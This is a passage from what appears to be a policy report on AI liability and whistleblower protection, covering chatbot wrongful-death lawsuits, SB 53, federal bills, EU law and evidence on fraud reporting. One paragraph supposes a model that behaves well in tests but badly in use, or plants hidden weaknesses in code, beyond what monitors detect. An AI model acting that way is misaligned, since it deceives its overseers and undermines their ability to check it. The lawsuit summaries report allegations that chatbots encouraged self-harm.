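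In the catastrophe example, though, insurance would change the decision only if the developer bought at least another $1 trillion of cover. With less, the precaution would save under $2 billion in liability and premiums combined, even if the insurer lowered its price to reflect the reduced risk in full. American nuclear reactor operators carry compulsory insurance and contribute to a shared pool under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and the two together provide roughly $16 billion, less than a fiftieth of the extra cover needed here.

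Insurers also set premiums from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. If an insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge them similar premiums, and the careless developer will have less reason to improve. Insurance looks more useful for harms such as data breaches and failed software, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from them.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

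Families are already testing how well liability works for smaller-scale harms. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that Character.AI's app, in which chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims and that the app was not a product.

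In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. Moen's review of the court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), explains that she treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Conway was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Neither ruling was a finding that the app caused the death.

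The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case formally ended in October, along with other families' suits. The terms are not in the court records. According to Moen, as of October 25, 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. A settlement can pay a family sooner and spare them a trial, but it leaves the legal questions open and can keep the company's records from the public.

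OpenAI faces more of these cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025 for negligence and for selling a defective product without proper warnings, among other claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated their case with eleven others, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases. The cases were still pending when KQED reported on December 1.

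Plaintiffs are also bringing new types of claim. The family of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop one of the resulting lawsuits, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by another family, which blames ChatGPT for the death of a woman with epilepsy and alleges that it drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

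State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. One of their examples is OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. If the states win, companies will face more legal risk when they break a voluntary commitment.

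### What the lawsuits changed

Character.AI changed its product before any court ordered it to. After the first lawsuits, it added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued.

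The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes, but the companies were also facing critical press coverage and pressure from politicians. It is also hard to say how well the changes work. In October 2026 a reporter tried and failed to reproduce behaviour that Kentucky's attorney general had alleged in a suit against Character.AI, including chatbots encouraging users to starve themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). One person's test cannot rule out rare failures, which matter most here. The changes also mainly protect teenagers, although several of the people who died were adults.

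The process was also slow. Character.AI restricted teenagers' conversations about a year after Garcia sued and more than a year and a half after her son died. That delay may be tolerable when a company can correct the harm and a court can compensate for it, at least in part, but such a process would be useless against a disaster that happens once.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Moen notes that a referee had approved its individual settlements with the families only the day before. A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and injured people it has not yet paid must usually wait with its other creditors.

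Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal costs, but it also spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to figures relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and on November 4 the bankruptcy court approved rules for selling the business, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A company can therefore run out of money to pay victims long before it causes a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Google, which was also a defendant, can still pay, which is one reason plaintiffs' lawyers like to sue a small company's wealthy partners.

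### Suing to prevent a catastrophe

Some plaintiffs are suing before the largest harms occur. On November 12, 2026, the four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a California court to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to civilisation. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the eight states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI for public nuisance.

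The nonprofits may struggle to have their claims heard on the merits. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they themselves lost money or property. Courts may also be reluctant to extend public nuisance law. *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Law360) reports that a state appeals court refused to revive four school districts' nuisance and negligence claims against social media companies over children's mental health.

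If a judge did grant such an order, the court would be doing a regulator's job, deciding which future models were too dangerous to build, probably with fewer technical staff than the agencies that critics already consider too weak. Because these suits aim to prevent the harm, they avoid the problem of a firm that cannot pay for it, but they rely on the kind of forecast that supporters of liability hoped to do without.

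### Europe's abandoned liability law

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their cases. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the injury, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the output, unless the company proved otherwise. The directive would have reduced a company's chance of escaping a lawsuit, which is Shavell's third factor, but it would not have made the company better able to pay damages.

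The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Victims who want to sue over a company's carelessness must therefore rely on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

People harmed by defective products will get more help from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence. Member states are due to apply it to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a business whose systems an AI agent broke into would still have to sue under national law.

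## Do insiders bring wrongdoing to light in time?

Courts usually hear about a danger after it has hurt someone. Employees could reveal it sooner, and supporters of whistleblower protection often argue that employees in other industries already do. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) states that whistleblower protections expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the best evidence comes from fraud and accidents in other industries.

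### The 40% figure

Both numbers match the *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). ACFE asked its members how the frauds they had investigated first came to light. Tips exposed 39.1% of them, but only 51.5% of the tips came from employees. Most of the others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 20% of the frauds, half the share that Ganz and Koch give. If every anonymous tip also came from an employee, the figure would be about 26%.

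The latest edition of the survey, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), has similar results:

| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed by a tip from anyone | 39.1% | 43% |
| Share of tips that came from employees | 51.5% | 55% |
| Frauds exposed by employees' tips (the two rows above multiplied) | About 20% | About 24% |
| Frauds exposed by internal audit | 16.5% | 15% |
| Frauds exposed by management review | 13.4% | 13% |

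Employees still expose more frauds than internal auditors do, but their lead is much smaller than it appears from the quoted figures. The surveys also don't show how many of these tips depended on legal protection. A customer who complains about a false invoice has no job at the company to lose, and many employees would report a colleague for stealing even if no law protected them.

A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that ACFE's surveys cover people who cheat their own employer, for example by padding their expenses or taking bribes from suppliers. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know, whereas a frontier developer that hid a worrying test result would itself be the wrongdoer. Employees seem more likely to go outside the company first when they suspect someone powerful. In the 2016 survey, whistleblowers took 7.4% of all tips to the police or a regulator first,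 but 20.4% of tips about executives or senior managers.

In the 2026 survey, frauds exposed by tips had typically lasted 12 months, the same as those exposed by internal audits. Automated monitoring of transactions caught far fewer frauds, but caught them after a median of 7 months. Frauds typically lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel and 17 months elsewhere, although organisations that set up hotlines probably have other good controls too.

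### Who exposes fraud by the company itself

Frauds that a company's own leaders are responsible for make a better comparison. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each major fraud at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. After removing smaller companies, dismissed cases and suits that looked frivolous, they had 216 alleged frauds and read roughly 800 news articles on each.

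The most famous whistleblower was not always the first to raise concerns. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, became known for warning its chairman about the accounts in 2001, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with raising concerns first, because it had questioned Enron's accounting the year before. To check their method, they looked at share prices around the dates when they judged that each fraud had come to light. Prices fell by about 20% on average over two days, so investors had probably not known about the frauds earlier.

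Of the 152 frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. The media and regulators of particular industries exposed 13% each, and auditors about 10%. The SEC, which is responsible for policing this kind of fraud, exposed only 7%.

Employees were the best single source, but they were the first to reveal the fraud in only one case out of six. Their true share may be somewhat higher, because a journalist or short seller can conceal an employee's tip. Even so, a government that relied only on employees would have missed most of these frauds or learned of them later.

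Inside access also mattered less in the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, and having inside information no longer made a measurable difference to who exposed the fraud. They attribute this to outsiders' willingness to do expensive detective work when enough is at stake. The stakes are high in AI too, but a short seller can start from a company's published accounts, while an outsider has much less to work with when a developer uses a dangerous model only internally.

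These percentages cover only frauds that were discovered. In later research, the same three economists estimated that about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. So employees, auditors, journalists and regulators together may miss most of them.

### What happens after a report

When regulators already suspect wrongdoing, an insider may also help by telling them which documents to ask for. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared federal cases with and without a whistleblower. It identified whistleblowers from 934 complaints that employees made between 2002 and 2010 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles claims of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. In cases with a whistleblower, companies and their staff paid larger penalties, guilty executives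 received longer prison sentences, and regulators started proceedings sooner.

The finding on speed is less certain than the one on penalties. The legal commentary publisher JD Supra summarised an earlier draft in which whistleblowers added more than $16 billion to penalties but lengthened investigation and enforcement by an average of ten months. Both findings on speed could be right, because regulators who receive more evidence may start sooner and then have more to investigate.

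It is also hard to tell how much the whistleblowers affected the penalties. A serious fraud may attract both a whistleblower and a heavy penalty, even if the whistleblower adds nothing to the case. Call and colleagues studied only cases that regulators pursued, so their results don't cover reports that regulators ignored. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, an earlier version of the study linked whistleblower complaints to 145 of the 1,133 companies that faced enforcement, or about 13%.

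Regulators have ignored some good reports. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, told the SEC in May 2000 that the investment manager Bernie Madoff was running a fraud. He says he reported his concerns five times. The scheme collapsed only in December 2008, when Madoff's clients asked for more money than he had. Markopolos had never worked for Madoff, but an employee with the same evidence would have depended on the same officials to act.

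The SEC's whistleblower office received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and has a staff of only 30 to 50, according to Beri and Baker. The SEC says two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips. *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement*, an opinion piece on Schneier on Security, argues that many tips are hard to act on and that the programme has not increased the number of enforcement actions. A whistleblower office for AI would probably receive far fewer tips, but its staff would need scarcer skills to judge them.

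The best evidence that reports prevent later wrongdoing is Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017). Wilde, one of Call's co-authors, used the same kind of OSHA complaints to study what companies did next. Companies that faced a complaint became less likely to misreport their finances, and less aggressive about avoiding tax, than similar companies that did not. This suggests that a report can be valuable even if it comes too late to stop the original wrongdoing. But a company under suspicion may also have new managers, nervous auditors and a regulator watching it, and their influence is difficult to separate from that of the report.

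Internal reports may help as well. The 2020 study of nearly two million such reports, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, used records from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting systems for employers. In a 2018 article for *Harvard Business Review*, they wrote that companies whose staff used the system much more than average (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. However, many reports to these systems are about matters like bullying and discrimination, and a company that handles those complaints well will not necessarily listen to an engineer who wants to delay a product.

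### How long it takes

Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers, following each from the discovery of a problem to its disclosure. They chose the cases at random from lists on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields on subjects such as the wrongdoing, the organisation and the whistleblower's motives.

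In 80% of the cases, the wrongdoing was continuous rather than a single event. For 19 of these, Beri and Baker could establish when it ended, and the median duration was three years. About a quarter lasted eight years or more, and the two longest lasted 26 and 38 years.

The whistleblowers' hesitation probably explains only a small part of this delay, since at least two thirds of them first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Most of the remaining time must have passed before they discovered it or after they first reported it. Many reported internally before going outside, and an employee who tries a manager, then a director and then a regulator can lose weeks or months at each step.

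A report often didn't end an organisation's troubles. At least 67% of the cases involved an organisation that an earlier whistleblower had reported, and at least 53% involved one that someone later reported again. This fits poorly with the deterrence that Wilde found, but the typical organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, and one that size can have several unrelated scandals.

The sample is small and biased. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out the people nobody listened to, so every report in the study eventually had some success. A scandal that ran for years is also more likely to become famous, so three years is probably too high for wrongdoing in general. Beri and Baker acknowledge they would ideally have included failed reports and cases in which everyone kept quiet.

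### Warnings before accidents

People's worries about AI are closer to accidents than to fraud, because engineers can notice a danger even when nobody has broken the law. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

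The crash helped persuade the government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and alerts the people who can fix the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

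Flying has become much safer since then, but nobody can say how many crashes these reports prevented, because airlines also made many other improvements, such as installing alarms to warn pilots flying too close to the ground. The system shows that people will report mistakes in large numbers, including their own, when it is safe to do so. AI developers could learn from one another's near misses in the same way, although SB 53 does not require them to report most of these.

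Aviation also has a case in which an internal concern did not prevent harm. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether new flight-control software for the 737 MAX would be vulnerable if a single sensor failed, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee. Boeing kept a design that relied on one sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people in total.

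Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, gave a stronger warning about a different problem. In June 2018 he urged Boeing to stop production because he believed exhausted workers were making dangerous mistakes. Investigators mainly blamed the crashes on other causes, especially the software's design. An insider can be right that a company is cutting corners without knowing which mistake will cause deaths.

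Two of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worked on unusual technology, and their warnings had very different results. Walter Tamosaitis was an engineer on a nuclear waste treatment plant at Hanford, in Washington State. In 2010 he warned that the design might not keep the waste properly mixed, which could let explosive gas build up. A federal safety board investigated his complaint about how managers treated such concerns. In 2012, before the plant had treated any waste, the Energy Department halted construction on parts of it while engineers worked on the technical problems. Others had raised similar doubts, so Tamosaitis does not deserve all the credit.

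David Lochridge warned his employer, OceanGate, in January 2018 that its experimental Titan submersible might be unsafe. The company fired him, and he complained to OSHA. In June 2023, more than five years after his warning, the Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. A Coast Guard inquiry concluded in 2025 that OSHA had not investigated in time and that the two agencies had coordinated poorly, which it called a missed opportunity for the government to intervene.

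Hindsight makes insiders look more perceptive than they are. After a disaster, investigators search years of emails for the person who was right, but nobody collects the false alarms. Hindsight can also make companies look less responsive than they are, because when a company heeds a warning, there may be no accident to investigate.

### How far this applies to AI

This evidence applies best to AI problems that resemble fraud. A company might skip a test that its safety framework requires, alter a result or describe a safeguard that does not exist. Someone has to carry out each of these acts, which usually leave a trail of emails or logs, and SB 53 has made several of them illegal for large developers. An employee who reports one can point to a document and a broken promise, and an investigator can check both.

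Other dangers may break no law, and recognising them takes judgement. Two engineers may look at the same test and disagree about whether the model would help someone build a weapon. An employee who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe has good reason to warn an official, but the official cannot confirm the warning the way an accountant can confirm that an invoice was forged. The official may need to test the model, which takes time and access. Such reports will therefore probably lead to action less often than reports of fraud, even when they are correct.

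AI teams are also small. Perhaps a dozen people know about a particular test result, so an anonymous report is easier to trace than at one of the huge organisations in Beri and Baker's sample. Many of those people are friends, and they may later want jobs at the same few companies. Beri and Baker expect these close ties to worsen the social consequences of reporting. But many AI employees already worry openly about their work, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did, and people with rare skills can find new jobs more easily than most whistleblowers.

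Employees of AI companies usually know more than regulators, but they can report only what they have noticed. A model might behave well in every test but badly in use, or plant a weakness in code that nobody reads. Even METR, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, was not confident that it could detect such dangers. Better tests and monitoring would help more with these dangers than making employees more willing to speak up. If monitoring did find something, an employee could make sure that managers didn't conceal it.

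AI also leaves less time to act. The typical tip in ACFE's survey exposed a fraud that had run for about a year, and a court can partly repair the damage from such a fraud. But OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between May and September 2026, so a report that took a year could easily concern a model that the company had already replaced. Replacing the model won't undo the harm if someone has stolen its weights or used it to make a pathogen. An engineer who learns a week before release that colleagues skipped a biological weapons test has only that week to reach someone who can delay the release.

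## Does legal protection change what employees do?

An engineer with one week to stop a release also has to decide whether to risk retaliation by speaking up. Supporters of whistleblower laws expect a ban on retaliation to make that decision easier. Critics suspect that some of these laws protect employees less than they appear to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

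SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its effect on employees is still unknown. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised report on disclosures by covered employees. These reports may show how many employees made disclosures, but not how many stayed silent. For now, the best evidence is the wording of the law and the behaviour of employees in other industries.

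### Who can report what in California

SB 53 protects all employees when they report a breach of the law, but only covered employees have protection when they report a danger that involves no breach.

Whether someone is a covered employee depends partly on the definition of a critical safety incident, which in this part of the law includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. LawAI points out that everyone who works on information security might therefore qualify. It expects most people whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but courts may have to decide. An engineer might find out whether she is covered only after she has reported a danger, lost her job and sued.

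The law could have settled in advance which employees are covered. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, and a company that does so by individual letter has to decide who gets one. But a company can post a workplace notice instead, which leaves it unclear who is covered.

Contractors have neither level of protection because lawmakers removed them from the bill in its last weeks. LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Staff at outside firms that test models also get no protection, even if they help with a government investigation. The law doesn't protect employees' relatives either, which matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

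A covered employee who reports a danger must also have reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, and calls the threshold unprecedented. The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that might kill hundreds of people one at a time may not qualify. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so LawAI concludes that an attack directed by a criminal falls outside the definition.

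In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) thinks such qualifications could deter people with valid concerns and expects companies to exploit them in court. The "reasonable cause" standard helps a little because it can protect an employee who is wrong about the danger. But few engineers can estimate with any confidence whether a danger would reach the law's threshold.

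### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from their anonymous internal channel, and their responses to them, with their officers and directors at least every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a complaint from the board, although the board could still learn of it long after a model is released.

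The channel's legal protection also has a gap, which LawAI identified. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she sends an honest report based on weak evidence and the company works out who wrote it, SB 53 may not protect her from dismissal, even though she was allowed to use the channel.

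The law also doesn't specify who should run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. In their guide to AI whistleblower law, Ganz and Koch recommend putting the board in charge and keeping the channel independent of executives and the legal team.

### After a dismissal

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 a senior safety executive at OpenAI lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

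SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employee to win because it shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. She doesn't have to prove that her report was the main reason for the dismissal.

Under the text in AGORA, the court must issue an appropriate order before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during any appeal. The court must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An order that kept the engineer in her job during the case could be worth more to her than damages several years later.

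California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee who reports a safety incident, but up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, such as hiding the incident.

A lawsuit by the employee might cost the company more. LawAI reads SB 53 as entitling her to damages, but Luskin objects that the law doesn't specify back pay or compensation, and expects more litigation over what an employee who wins can receive. Luskin also notes that SB 53 still allows companies to require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker rather than a court resolves the dispute. California probably could not have banned such requirements, because federal law overrides most state limits on arbitration.

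### Proposals in Congress

U.S. Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fix several of these problems. It would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry who report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had protection under similar wording for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe.

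The bill also protects reports of security flaws that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, whether or not anyone has tried. An employee who had the same worry about OpenAI's security as Leopold Aschenbrenner could report it to a regulator or a member of Congress.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights or force workers into arbitration.

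Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that the bill had not advanced since its introduction in May 2025. That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues described it in August.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, is less clear about whether it protects reports of danger. It defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, but it also protects disclosures covered by a statute written for government employees, including reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A company could argue that this statute does not apply to private workers. The worker's lawyer could reply that the reference to it would then be almost pointless.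 Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the statute's words about danger into the bill.

The draft's override of state laws could also weaken California's protections. The state's general whistleblower law would survive, but a court might decide that the draft overrides SB 53's special protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

In July Obernolte and his colleagues introduced part of this framework separately, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the same catastrophic threshold as SB 53 and was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, and its supporters will have to start again.

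### The European channel

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects many more kinds of people than SB 53 does, but it covers breaches of specified EU laws rather than danger as such. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who sees such a developer ignoring one can often describe it as a breach.

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act. Ganz and Koch, who both advised the office on it, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. The directive's protection against retaliation has applied to reports about the Act only since August 2, 2026, so for the channel's first eight months, an employee who used it could not rely on the directive if the employer found out.

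The directive generally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. These deadlines reassure people that someone is reading their reports, but they are slow for an engineer whose company will release a model next week.

An engineer in San Francisco can also send a report to the AI Office, but European law probably would not stop her American employer from dismissing her for it. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients for reports of catastrophic risk.

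| | Status | Who it protects | Which dangers count without a breach of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees, but only covered employees for reports of danger | Dangers from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In committee | Current and former employees and contractors | "Substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security |
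| Defence-bill amendment | Proposed in June 2026 | Nearly the same as the Act | Nearly the same as the Act |
| Great American AI Act | Draft from June 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Possibly "substantial and specific" dangers, by reference to another statute |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force; has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, relatives and others | None |

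### What companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic had published their internal reporting policies by early 2026. As written, OpenAI's policy covers more people and more dangers than SB 53. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework. It also promised that its non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, which no American law on AI guarantees.

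A published policy helps an employee learn her options without asking anyone, since asking might attract attention. It also lets outsiders compare companies. But an employee who relies on a company's promise may have no remedy if the company breaks it, and the company can rewrite the policy. A developer could make its promise binding by including it in its SB 53 framework.

### Retaliation elsewhere

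Between 57% and 67% of the 30 well-known whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation, depending on how cases with unclear records are counted.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

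Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of these whistleblowers, and social pressure discouraged at least 47%. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. All 30 spoke up anyway, so the study does not show how many other people stayed silent because of the same fears. It also does not compare people with and without legal protection.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and banned public companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees did not expose a larger share of corporate frauds afterwards. Their data ended in 2004, so the law had little time to work, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who expects a ban on retaliation to be enough.

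One possible reason is that employees rarely won. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the Act's first three years. Only 3.6% of the employees who complained won at the first stage, and only 6.5% of those who appealed won before an administrative judge. Some complaints were probably weak, and others failed because officials read the law narrowly. Grassley's bill would send AI workers through much the same Department of Labor procedure. The bill's option of a jury trial could help, but Congress would be unwise to assume that its generous remedies will reach many people.

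*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, provides stronger evidence that the cost of retaliation matters. They studied changes in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator. This suggests that employees report more when retaliation would cost them less, even if nothing else about the law changes.

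The effect will not be the same size in AI. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, which is very little compared with what an AI engineer stands to lose. According to self-reported figures in Ganz and Koch's guide, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity.

### Paying people to report

None of the laws or bills above rewards whistleblowers with a share of the penalty. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects. According to Bullock and Arnold, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each. Most people who report get nothing, and only 47 received an award in the 2024 financial year.

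Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government typically receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered. These rewards are a plausible explanation for the difference, but false bills may also be easier for an ordinary employee to recognise than false accounts.

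Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, also found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker also describe interviews with 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, all of whom had sued under the False Claims Act and could have received a payment. Their leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia, so a reward may partly compensate people for harm that no court will recognise.

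### Why motives matter

The economists Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur argue in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009) that the best policy depends on why people report. Their model considers three motives:

- **Conscience.** The employee reports if staying silent would feel worse than the likely retaliation. What officials do with the report matters little to her.
- **Preventing harm.** The employee also considers how likely officials are to act and how much harm they would prevent.
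- **Punishing the employer.** The employee cares about how much the report will hurt the company, and might report even a minor problem.

If most AI employees want to prevent harm, hiring capable investigators should bring in more reports, because a report will be more likely to achieve something. Employees who only want a clear conscience would respond much less to this, and may respond better to protection from retaliation. Heavier fines appeal most to people with grudges, so officials might have to check more of the resulting reports carefully.

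Whistleblowers can have mixed motives. At least 87% of those in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. A grudge doesn't make a report false, so a government that ignored everyone with a grudge would miss some accurate warnings.

Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) concludes, in Beri and Baker's summary, that the reward should rise with the company's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose. Both could be very large in AI. The reward must still be smaller than the fine, or the company and the whistleblower could break the law together, collect the reward and share the profit.

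Larger rewards also tempt people to lie. An invented example shows why this could make companies less careful.

1. A company that breaks a rule has a 40% chance of a $10 million fine. A company that obeys has a 5% chance, because officials sometimes believe a false report. Breaking the rule therefore costs an extra $3.5 million on average.
2. The government raises its rewards. More people report, truthfully and falsely, and the chances of a fine rise to 50% for a company that breaks the rule and 30% for one that obeys.
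3. Breaking the rule now costs an extra $2 million. Officials catch more offenders, but companies have less reason to obey.

Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. A good whistleblower office can reject false tips, as financial regulators do every year. Identifying them should be manageable when a report concerns a missing document or a skipped test. Reports about how dangerous a model is are harder to check, so it would be sensible to begin by rewarding people who expose clear breaches of law.

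### An engineer with $2 million to lose

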